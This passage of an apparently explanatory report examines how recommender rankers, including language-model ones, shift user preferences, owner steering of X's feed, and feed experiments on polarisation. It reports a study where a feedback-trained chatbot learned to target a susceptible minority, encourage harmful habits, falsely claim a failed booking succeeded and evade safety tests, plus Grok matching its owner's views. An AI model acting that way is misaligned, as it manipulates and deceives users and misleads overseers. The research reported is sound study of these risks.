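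None of this shows that these tests favoured versions that changed people's tastes, since people also come back to a service because it is good. Krueger and colleagues repeatedly copied the learners' trained parameters within a single run, which is a much tighter form of selection than choosing between two releases every few weeks. Their result could plausibly extend to A/B tests, but they didn't test whether it does.

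One possible remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it made itself. In tests, it worked in the simple games but not in the news recommender. A platform could try something similar by moving users between versions of its ranker every day, but it could then no longer measure any version's long-term effects, including the harmful ones.

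### A susceptible minority

A system can treat a few people very differently without this showing in its average results. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training that produced this behaviour in chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training. In each of several rounds, the model answered simulated users, another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training made the approved answers more likely.

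In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as drug use. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. When only 2 per cent of users did, the model learned to identify them from the background information about each user, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background information did not describe those users as gullible.

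Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75 per cent of the data. The harmful behaviour hardly declined, but the model scored better on safety tests, which could mislead anyone relying on them.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool had failed, filtering stopped the model from lying that the booking had succeeded and led it to talk users out of booking instead.

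With 2 per cent of users susceptible, standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the trained model and the original.

The experiment is indirect evidence about feeds, because all the users were simulated and a chatbot can write whatever gets approval, whereas a ranker has to choose from existing items. But a ranker learns from reactions in a similar way, and it often has a much longer record of each person. Suppose a new ranker finds material that raises viewing time by half among 2 per cent of users and changes nothing for anyone else. Average viewing time rises by 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 per cent, which would look like an ordinary but very successful release. The company could find the cause only if it happened to break the result down by the right group.

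### Loops without planning or selection

A short-sighted ranker can also end up showing B by accident. If something puts B into the feed once, the ranker will soon estimate B at 0.8 and keep showing it.

Something like this may have happened in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video apps. To encourage people to go to bed, the company slightly raised the ranking scores of clips in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, and stopped for each user once one such clip had appeared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and total use by 2.18 per cent. Engagement was still higher weeks after the campaign ended.

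Luo and colleagues think the app had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected few reactions that could correct its estimate of their interest. The sleep clips supplied the missing reactions, and the ranker then recommended more videos of that kind. On this reading, the ranker detected a taste that people already had. The company still got the opposite of what it wanted, because the ranker learned from the new data.

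The effect is surprisingly large. The boost raised the share of users who received a reminder from about 2 to 18 per cent. If it worked only through those extra viewers, each of them spent extra time in the app equal to more than 13 per cent of an average user's total, after one clip that was usually under thirty seconds long. That is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere, but it is still evidence from a deployed system that a brief change to the ranking can have effects that continue after it ends, through the feedback loop.

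#### Simulated loops with language models

A language model adds its own output to the feedback loop, since its profiles, invented interactions and recommendations can end up in later training data. Park and colleagues built *EchoTrace* to follow this over five simulated periods, using records of films, books and local businesses. In each period, a system recommended to each person as many items as that person had really consumed. The simulation counted every recommended item as consumed and then retrained the system.

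In the system where a language model recommended items directly, users split into two increasingly separate groups. The distance between the groups' average embeddings grew from 3.73 to 9.29 on the film data, while a conventional recommender showed little or no such trend. The groups did not differ much in favourite genres or in the popularity of the films recommended to them, so ordinary differences in taste don't explain the split well. Accuracy also fell, by up to 6 per cent on one measure.

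Park and colleagues suspect that the model was relying on its own earlier recommendations. For 86 to 92 per cent of users, the model gave most attention to an item that the simulation had added to their history. When the researchers replaced half of the added items with people's real choices, the figure fell to between 45 and 65 per cent, and accuracy improved over the five periods. The attention figures may have a simpler explanation, because the added items were also the newest in each history, and a model that favours recent items would produce much the same numbers.

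*EchoTrace* acknowledges that it is a stress test, because its users consume everything the feed recommends and real people don't. It also can't measure a change in taste, since its users never choose anything.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate shoppers. In each of 15 rounds, the model picked one of five recommended products for each shopper, and the researchers then retrained the recommender. The range of product categories on offer narrowed in most cases, and at first it narrowed fastest under the two conventional recommenders. The next table shows the average overlap between two shoppers' lists after the last round, from 0 for no shared products to 1 for identical lists.

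| Recommender | Type | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec (open version) | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, but OneRec had the highest overlap for toys. Item codes built from shoppers' behaviour led to more narrowing than semantic IDs built from content. Larger models kept more variety. The researchers left out reinforcement learning to keep the comparison fair, so the result may not hold for commercial systems that use it.

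The two simulations don't really contradict each other, because one measured distances inside the model and the other measured the products on offer. They also make different assumptions about people. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explicitly assumes that simulated users choose from the recommended list with a set probability and otherwise choose on their own. *EchoTrace*'s main test in effect sets that probability to 1.

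Simulated people may not react as real people would. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model users saw only action and horror films and gradually rated those genres higher. Real people may do the same, but a language model might also rate horror highly just because its memory contains a long list of horror films. The paper calls for further validation with other data.

### Reasons for doubt

Most deployed rankers predict reactions to the next few items and plan very little. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) notes that most recommenders built on language models also aim for the immediate response. Changing someone's taste is also hard to learn, because the benefit comes late and is hard to separate from the effects of everything else in the person's life, whereas showing people what they already like gets a good response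 immediately. Krueger and colleagues themselves say that the incentive to improve predictions may outweigh the incentive to change the audience.

There is also little direct evidence of lasting preference shifts in real users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Luo and colleagues' experiment doesn't provide such evidence, because they believe users already had those tastes.

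A system can influence people without planning ahead. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted ranker still shifted tastes, and the celebrity clips had lasting effects without any plan to increase use. Williams and colleagues found manipulation after training on conversations of one or two turns. When they used up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. Some platforms have also used reinforcement learning, which can optimize for long-term results, for years. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that brought significant gains in live systems.

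The lack of evidence about real users is harder to answer. Launch tests could easily miss a shift in taste because they are short and record only what people do, which can look the same whether someone has acquired a new taste or discovered one they already had. But this doesn't mean that shifts are common. The simulations show that a learning system can exploit a change in taste if the change is possible and raises the system's reward. It is unknown whether any commercial ranker has done so. Accidental loops are the more likely problem for now, because they need no planning and at least one large platform seems to have had one.

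Training a ranker for longer-term results could even help. The system in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* uses a language model to filter out categories a person has seen too often, and reinforcement learning then picks the items. Its stated goal is long-term satisfaction. But a platform that can measure only return visits may end up training its ranker to increase those instead.

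### What a language model adds

A language model can work with a richer description of a person. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a live recommender that uses written profiles of people's interests. The profiles raised the number of active users by 0.03 per cent. The paper reports that they also work better than older methods when there is little data about someone, and that they turn chance discoveries into "sustained, long-term interests". Many people would welcome that, but the same result would appear if the system had given people interests they'd rather not have, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the number of active users.

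Closer matching can also strengthen a feedback loop. In the replayed YouTube histories, two of three language models moved extreme videos up for people who had already watched some. Ghasemian and colleagues point out that people's momentary choices often differ from their underlying preferences, yet platforms treat those choices as signs of what people want. A ranker that follows someone's history more closely therefore also gives more weight to choices that don't reflect their underlying preferences.

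A language model also helps the ranker generalise to new items. A ranker that identifies videos only by number has to show B to learn that people come to like it, and this teaches it nothing about a new video C. If a language model represents C as similar to B, the ranker can immediately apply what it has learned about B to C. If B feeds lonely people's grievances, removing it would achieve little, because the ranker could treat the next similar clip the same way. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour spread like this in their chatbots, from one kind of conversation to others. Corrections can spread too, so a single "not interested" might remove a whole group of similar videos from someone's feed.

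A richer description of a user may also be wrong. When Park and colleagues had a language model guess the occupations of 5,400 film viewers, 93 per cent of the guesses were incorrect. The model labelled many viewers film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the data, and the error rate stayed above 93 per cent throughout the simulated loop. Clicks may not correct such a mistake. If a feed shows mostly art-house films to a viewer mislabelled as a critic, and she clicks on the best of them, her clicks will seem to confirm the profile.

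## Deliberate steering by owners, advertisers and outsiders

The shifts described so far can happen without anyone intending them, but people can also steer a ranking on purpose. Owners have opinions and favourite accounts, advertisers pay for attention, and sellers and campaigners want their own material near the top. There seems to be no documented case of anyone covertly steering a deployed ranker through a language model. The nearest cases come from older rankers, experiments and theory, and the table lists them starting with the best supported.

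| Case | Evidence | Does a language model do the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter multiplied the scores of paying accounts (2023) | Published source code | No |
| Twitter multiplied the scores of its owner's posts (2023) | Insiders and internal documents; the owner disputes it | No |
| Sellers' wording changes which product comes first | Controlled experiments, none in a live shop | Yes |
| X raised its owner's reach before an election (2024) | Statistics, with a rival explanation | No |
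| X's newer ranker has learned a political slant | An argument, plus data from the older ranker | It borrows a language model's design |
| A model favours ordinary posts that help to sell ads | Theory | It could |

### Where a small edit is enough

Language models add several ways an owner could change what millions of people see with a small edit. One is to change the definition of a label. Suppose a platform uses a language model to label posts as alarmist and then ranks those posts lower. Adding "unproven claims about product safety" to the definition of "alarmist" would also reduce the reach of a manufacturer's critics, without any change to the scoring formula. Meta's model processes every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels, so changing a definition there could affect 2 billion daily users.

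A reranker's prompt is just as easy to edit. In Ghasemian and colleagues' YouTube experiment, a longer instruction was enough to make the language models demote extreme videos. An owner could use an equally short instruction to ask for less criticism of a government.

Score weights and exemptions are older tools for steering rankings. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X doesn't apply its automatic reply-spam labels to large accounts. There may be good reasons for this exemption, but it also favours people who are already prominent.

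Steering through training data or rewards is the hardest to trace. Kuaishou's engineers reduced the reach of content farms by changing OneRec's reward, and an owner could reduce a political party's reach the same way.

### The boosts of 2023

The clearest case of an owner intervening in ranking did not involve a language model. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, published in February 2023, draws on interviews with insiders and internal documents. Musk's post about the Super Bowl had received about 9.1 million views, against nearly 29 million for President Biden's. Musk's deputies warned engineers that they could lose their jobs, and about 80 people worked on raising his view counts. By Monday afternoon, the ranking system multiplied the score of every Musk post by 1,000 and exempted his account from the rules that stop any one account from flooding the feed.

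According to Fortune (2023), Musk called the report "bogus" and said he was going after the employee he blamed for it. He had joked publicly about force-feeding people his posts and promised "adjustments". Platformer reported that the boost remained, at a factor below 1,000. Techdirt's *Forget Shadow Banning, Now Elon Is Shadow Boosting Accounts He Likes* recounts that Platformer later obtained a list of other favoured accounts.

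The multiplier was secret, but its effect was obvious because people opened the app to a dozen or more Musk posts. A factor of 1.2 might have gone unnoticed. The size of the operation also made it harder to hide, since any of those 80 people could talk to a journalist, whereas adding a sentence to a prompt might take only one or two people.

Twitter's code, published the following month, contained another boost, which by default multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Mi3, an Australian marketing publication, reported that engineers could set the multiplier for followers anywhere from 0 to 100. In the earlier example, post A scored 0.10 and ranked below post B, which scored 0.20. If only A's author subscribed, A would tie with B at 0.20 in non-followers' feeds and rank above it at 0.40 in followers' feeds.

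A preference learned in training could have the same effect as a multiplier of 4 in the code. If it led the ranker to put the chance of a reply to post A at 0.04 instead of 0.01, A would also score 0.40. Anyone who reads the code can find the multiplier and argue about it, but the extra 0.03 would be part of one prediction among billions, and that prediction might be correct.

In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan warns that a score two to four times higher does not necessarily mean two to four times the reach, because reach also depends on how people react. He adds that the subscription page advertised priority for replies but did not mention the boost for ordinary posts. So subscribers' readers, and perhaps some subscribers, had no easy way to learn of the boost before the code was published.

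The code also checked whether a post's author was Musk, a prominent Democrat or a prominent Republican. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics article explains that these flags fed statistics to the company's A/B testing system. The flags did not raise anyone's score, but they could still have influenced the ranking, because a team that drops every change that lowers the owner's numbers will gradually end up with a ranking that suits the owner. Twitter deleted this part of the public code soon after outsiders noticed it.

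### Changes in reach on X

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) examines what the ranking did in practice. It uses data collected from 806 Americans between 11 and 27 February 2023, with a ranked and a chronological version of each person's feed from the same moment. Most of its comparisons use 376 of these people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, matched on age, income and similar traits.

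Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 and in the ranked feeds of 179. The Super Bowl took place on 12 February, so most of the collection period came after the reported boost. The boost may explain part of the difference, but the study did not test for it.

Right-leaning accounts gained reach in the ranked feed, even among Democrats. Their posts were more often agitating (30 per cent, against 22 per cent for left-leaning accounts and 12 per cent for neutral ones). Musk had replied to or reposted 99 of these right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict, and his attention was associated with about 4 more viewers per 1,000 users for an account. Once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for posting style, verification and Musk's attention, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach,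 and paying for a subscription made no detectable difference.

These are correlations from one unusual fortnight, and the statistical model explains only about a quarter of the variation between accounts. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled posts as agitating or not from their text alone, and its labels matched a researcher's only fairly well on a sample of 200 posts. Because of labelling errors, the estimated effect of party could include some of the effect of tone.

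Graham and Andrejevic studied a later period, from January to October 2024. They searched for the point where engagement suddenly changed and found it at 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president. The table compares the rise in engagement for Musk's account after that date with the rise for other prominent political accounts, as reported by The Independent. The last column divides one by the other.

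| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

The 138 per cent increase in Musk's views therefore falls to 52 per cent after we allow for the general rise. Relative to the other accounts, his views grew more than his likes, which is what we'd expect if X had pushed his posts to people with less interest in them. A burst of curiosity about Musk could also produce this pattern.

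The date seriously weakens the steering explanation. As Graham notes elsewhere, 13 July was also the day of the assassination attempt on Trump, when interest in American politics rose sharply and Musk became a leading figure in the campaign. Choosing a date because the numbers jump there also tends to make the jump look more significant than it is.

The second part of the study compared five popular accounts from each party. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports that Republican accounts gained more views after mid-July, but that reposts did not differ significantly between the parties. The sample may have missed posts because X had restricted researchers' access to data.

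Journalists at Fortune (2024) set up 12 accounts on X that neither followed Musk nor interacted with him. X showed all 12 his posts within two sessions. But a ranker has almost no data about a new account, and Musk was among the most popular people on the platform, so an ordinary rule favoring popular accounts might have had the same result. Faults can also look like steering. In July 2026, MediaPost reported that X had fixed a recommendation problem that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts people didn't follow.

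Investigators may find out more, because they can demand internal records. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a French case that began with complaints about changes to the algorithm and Musk's personal interventions. In May 2026 the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into a long list of suspected offences, including falsifying the operation of a data processing system. X "categorically denies any wrongdoing". The European Commission has been investigating X separately since 2023 and extended its work on X's recommender in January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Decoder reports that the Commission's investigation now covers the move to a Grok-based system.

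### Can an owner leave the slant to the model?

When X published its new ranker in January 2026, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Hamburg media institute Leibniz-HBI, argued in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the release was less transparent than it looked. He says earlier versions openly showed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republicans, whereas the new model learns from likes, replies and reposts. According to Wiedemann, populist and right-wing accounts win a disproportionate share of these with insults, disinformation and emotional posts, so the model learns to promote those accounts. He concludes that Musk no longer has to tell programmers to write his views into the algorithm.

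Wiedemann is probably wrong about the party flags, which collected statistics, but the rest of the argument has better support. It fits the study of the 2023 feeds, in which right-leaning accounts gained reach, apparently because of their tone and Musk's attention. The pattern also predates Musk's ownership. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Twitter's staff and outside academics moved about 2 million users to a chronological feed and found that the ranked feed favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. But *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that research of this kind leaves the inner parts of the algorithm unexplored. The results also come from the old ranker, and Wiedemann offers no measurements of the new one.

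X's later releases complicate the claim that its ranker rewards anger. According to the thread's reading of the December code, a predicted like adds 0.708 points to a post's score, a predicted mute subtracts 58.8, and a predicted report subtracts 234, enough to cancel about 330 predicted likes. A ranker with those weights should demote posts that are likely to make readers angry enough to report them. It should be much less likely to demote posts that make readers angry at somebody else, because people may like and share those.

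A ranker that has learned from outrage differs from one that someone has instructed to favour a political side. Comparing how a ranker treats equally inflammatory posts from opposite sides can show which kind it is. The outrage-trained ranker should treat the posts alike if readers react to them alike, and it would start to favour whichever side became better at provoking people. A ranker instructed to favour one side would keep doing so regardless of how readers reacted. Cutting the reward for angry replies would therefore help with the outrage-trained ranker but do little about the instructed one.

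The regression on the 2023 feeds is a rough version of this comparison, with mixed results. Right-leaning accounts had no advantage left after controlling for tone, which suggests that outrage explained it. Left-leaning accounts still had a disadvantage, and nobody knows whether it came from bad labels, something else about those accounts, or a decision at the company.

An owner who learns that the formula helps one side and keeps it for that reason has also made a choice. On Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence, this might be manipulation even if nobody wrote a political instruction. Such a choice would be very hard to prove, because doing so requires evidence of what the owner knew and wanted.

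A language model could also come to favour its owner without being ordered to. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that its chatbot Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject in order to match it. xAI said it corrected this by changing the prompts. People could catch the problem because the chatbot's searches were visible. The same behaviour could be harder to spot in a model that labels posts.

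### When one model picks posts and ads

In older feeds, one system typically ranks ordinary posts and another picks ads, largely based on advertisers' bids and users' predicted responses. The platform then mixes the two and labels the ads. Users generally know that the ads are there to make money, and keeping the two systems separate partly protects the ranking of ordinary posts from that aim.

Language models make it easier to drop the separation between ads and ordinary posts, since one model can represent posts, products and people in the same way. Meta already uses language models to choose ads and plans to build models that would serve both ads and ordinary posts.

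In an invented example, such a model fills two places, the first with an ordinary video and the second with an ad for walking boots. The person will probably enjoy a comedy clip slightly more than a hiking video, but is twice as likely to click the ad after the hiking video. An ad click is worth 5 points.

| First video | Its own score | Chance of an ad click | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
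| Hiking video | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28 |

The model would pick the comedy clip if it ranked the videos separately from the ad, but it picks the hiking video if it maximises the combined score. The boots carry a "sponsored" label. The hiking video doesn't, because nobody paid for it, and its maker may know nothing about the boots. The label is accurate, but it no longer covers all of advertising's influence, which now includes the choice of video.

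Nobody has shown that a platform does this. A company could prevent it by giving the model that ranks ordinary posts no reward from ads during training, or by keeping ad revenue out of the scoring of those posts. According to PPC Land, Musk promised in January 2026 to publish the code that picks both ordinary and advertising posts. Outsiders could then look for a link between the two, though the code would help less if the link existed only in what the model had learned.

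Chatbots have the same problem in a simpler form. Chu and Hou report that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for some American users in February 2026. The ads are clearly labelled and appear below the answer, which OpenAI says it generates independently of the ads. If so, the label marks all the paid influence. Meta's shopping agent is a harder case, because Meta plans to earn a commission on what people buy. A commission on every sale need not favour one product, but rates that differed between merchants would give Meta a reason to prefer some of them.

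Paid boosts for ordinary accounts resemble both ads and ordinary posts. After Twitter's 2023 release, the researcher Jonathan Stray pointed out that if a subscriber's boost counts as paid promotion, American regulators might require an ad label on the posts. Subscribers have a blue checkmark, but readers can't learn from it how the feed is ordered. The European Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, partly over these checkmarks, which it considered deceptive and likely to expose people to scams. The fine also covered poor advertising transparency, but it was not for steering the ranking. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government.

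### Content written to win

Outsiders can influence a ranking by changing the items being ranked, even though they cannot edit the ranking itself. Companies have long written web pages to rank higher in search results. Wording can matter more when a language model does the ranking, because it processes an item's text much more fully than a click-trained ranker does.

Chu and Hou measured this in their skincare experiments. An invented brand with the same rating, price and reviews as a famous one won only about 4 per cent of the time. They then rewrote the invented brand's description in five styles of marketing copy without changing the facts about the product. The table shows how often it beat the famous brand.

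| Style of copy | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to scientific authority | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73% |
| Praise from other customers | 7% | 69% | 81% | 51% |
| Price comparisons | 0% | 34% | 3% | 13% |
| Claims of scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% | 12% |
| Warnings about missing out | 0% | 25% | 2% | 10% |

Pressure to buy mostly had little effect on the models' choices, but text that looked like evidence had a strong effect, including evidence the researchers had made up. On average, the appeal to authority had the same effect as 0.17 extra stars, a 15 per cent discount or 1.9 times as many reviews. This effect isn't enormous, and a clearly better product should still win. But a seller can add such a sentence for free, and in a crowded category a sixth of a star may decide the order.

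The advantage of the authority style shrinks as more brands copy it. The researchers had nine invented brands compete against the famous one and varied how many used the style.

| Invented brands using it | Famous brand still wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 9 | 94% |

When all nine brands used the wording, it no longer set any of them apart, and the models went back to recommending the familiar brand. On the researchers' measure, a brand's gain fell from 0.802 to 0.007. Brands that kept their plain descriptions while others changed theirs received no recommendations, so every seller had a reason to adopt the wording. Shoppers would then get the same recommendation as before, but with dubious scientific claims in the product descriptions.

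These tests used chatbots that were given only short product descriptions. A real shop's ranker would also have data on sales, returns and clicks, which should weaken the effect. There is even less evidence about political campaigners. Agitating posts tended to reach more people in Twitter's 2023 feed, and the language models in Pagan and colleagues' audit picked polarising posts from a pool. A campaigner who writes to provoke may therefore do well under both kinds of ranker, but neither study tested posts written to influence a model.

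Models vary in how well they resist exaggerated marketing copy. Claude chose the invented brand 55 per cent of the time when the copy made moderate claims, 21 per cent when it combined authority with customer praise, and 9 per cent when its claims were aggressive. This pattern still rewards sellers who exaggerate moderately. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 69 to 93 per cent with aggressive claims, and Gemini chose the invented brand every time.

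Huang and colleagues retrained search models and reduced their preference for predictable prose, but this retraining would not help a ranker recognise a false clinical claim. Chu and Hou recommend that platforms verify the sources behind such claims. They argue that platforms can detect and block hidden instructions to a model, but that each listing's ordinary marketing copy is legitimate on its own, so market-wide rules may be needed.

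A platform that does try to filter can label ordinary users by mistake, as X's rules show. Its checks cover posts that fish for replies, AI-written replies under large accounts and the same text pasted many times. According to the thread, some of these labels last 30 days, and until early December they could also be applied to people answering a reply to their own post. X then rewrote the rule to exempt them.

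## How far a changed ranking changes people, and whether they notice

A boosted account or a flattering product description matters only if the new order changes what people do or think. To measure this, researchers give randomly chosen people a different ranking and compare them with people who keep the old one. Experiments on feeds usually find clear changes in behaviour and small or undetectable changes in beliefs. Experiments on search results find much larger changes of opinion, mostly among people who had barely formed one. A language model did the reordering in only one of the main experiments, but the others are relevant because people see the order of a feed and not the software that produced it.

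### Facebook and Instagram in newest-first order

During the 2020 US election campaign, Meta and outside academics tested changes to Facebook and Instagram on users who had agreed to take part. In one test, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some users got their posts in newest-first order for three months. They spent substantially less time on the platforms than users who kept the usual ranking. They also saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, polarisation on the issues or feelings about the other party.

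The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations in hostility between the parties. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) If switching to a chronological feed had any average effect on this hostility over those months, it was probably tiny.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises two experiments on Facebook. The first removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. These people saw less political news and spent about 5 per cent less time on Facebook than the comparison group, but their polarisation did not detectably change. The second cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third, and none of eight political attitudes measurably changed.

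In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later criticised the comparison with the group that kept the usual ranking. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

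Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length would contain about 59. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 per cent fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78 (59 / 0.76), which is 22 per cent fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41 per cent fewer. This estimate is rough. The correction should be smaller because the experiment had already run for about 40 days before the election, but it should be larger if a surge in election rumours hid part of the fall.

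Courthouse News reports that the journal *Science* published a letter from the original authors alongside the criticism. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had publicly announced the change to its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed it widely. The original paper had cautioned that a different ranking system might have given different results.

The dispute is about what people saw, but it also limits the finding on attitudes. For part of the experiment, the researchers compared the chronological feed with a ranking that Meta had made unusually strict. The ordinary ranking might have affected attitudes differently.

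### Switching X's ranking on and off

An experiment that only switches a ranking off can miss effects that the ranking has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching it on as well as off, without X's involvement. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of introducing the ranking. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who kept their original feed.

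| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations toward the conservative end of an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it on or off did not significantly change which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

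The ranked feed had a somewhat larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 per cent against 14.6) and a much smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3 per cent against 26.7). People who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching the ranking off did so little. People who leave the ranked feed still follow the accounts they found there, so they keep seeing those accounts' posts in the chronological feed. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had never switched.

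Someone who turns the ranking off may therefore think they have escaped its influence when part of it remains in the list of accounts they follow. For the same reason, the Facebook and Instagram experiment, which only switched the ranking off, could have missed much of the ranking's effect.

The result for switching the ranked feed on has weaknesses. It rests on 1,206 people who had all been using the chronological feed although X's default was the ranked one, and they may react differently from people who never changed the setting. The contrast between switching on and switching off remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but people who want more control over their feeds could differ in ways the survey did not measure. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. The experiment also took place more than two years before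 X released its Grok-based ranker, so the figures don't describe today's feed.

### A language model reorders the feed

In July and August 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model and a browser extension to reorder volunteers' X feeds before the posts appeared (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). The model checked every political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

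The participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least some politics. After three ordinary days, the extension reordered feeds for seven days in two parallel experiments:

- In the first, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, an average of 85 posts per person per day.
- In the second, it inserted about 11 hostile posts per person per day near other posts in the feed. They came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's own politics.

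Control groups installed the same extension and had the same delay of about three seconds, but their feeds kept X's order. In total, 1,256 people completed the study. The table shows the differences from the control groups on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
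| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

A change of two points is small, although Piccardi and colleagues calculate that it equals about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 points in the later survey for people who saw fewer hostile posts. The changes in anger and sadness were no longer detectable in that survey. It took place the day after the experiment, so it cannot show how long the change in warmth lasted.

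The number of visits, the time spent on X and the rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly. A company that relied on those measures, with a sample this small, would have missed the ranking's effect on how people felt about one another. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, and a gap of that size would be significant in a much larger test, such as a large platform might run. But the company would count it as a loss of engagement, and the results wouldn't include the warmer feelings.

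Piccardi and colleagues produced this effect deliberately, but a platform might produce something similar by accident. In Pagan and colleagues' audit, language models selected posts that were more polarising overall than the pool they came from, even when the prompt only asked for a ranking. The two studies defined polarising content differently, though, so we can't use the audit to estimate how much such a ranker would change people's feelings.

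### Search results and video order

Reported effects are much larger in search experiments. The Week's *Google's algorithm can sway undecided voters by more than 20 percent* describes five randomised experiments that Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015, with more than 4,500 participants in the United States and India. Putting pages that supported one candidate at the top of the search results shifted undecided voters' preferences towards that candidate by 20 per cent or more.

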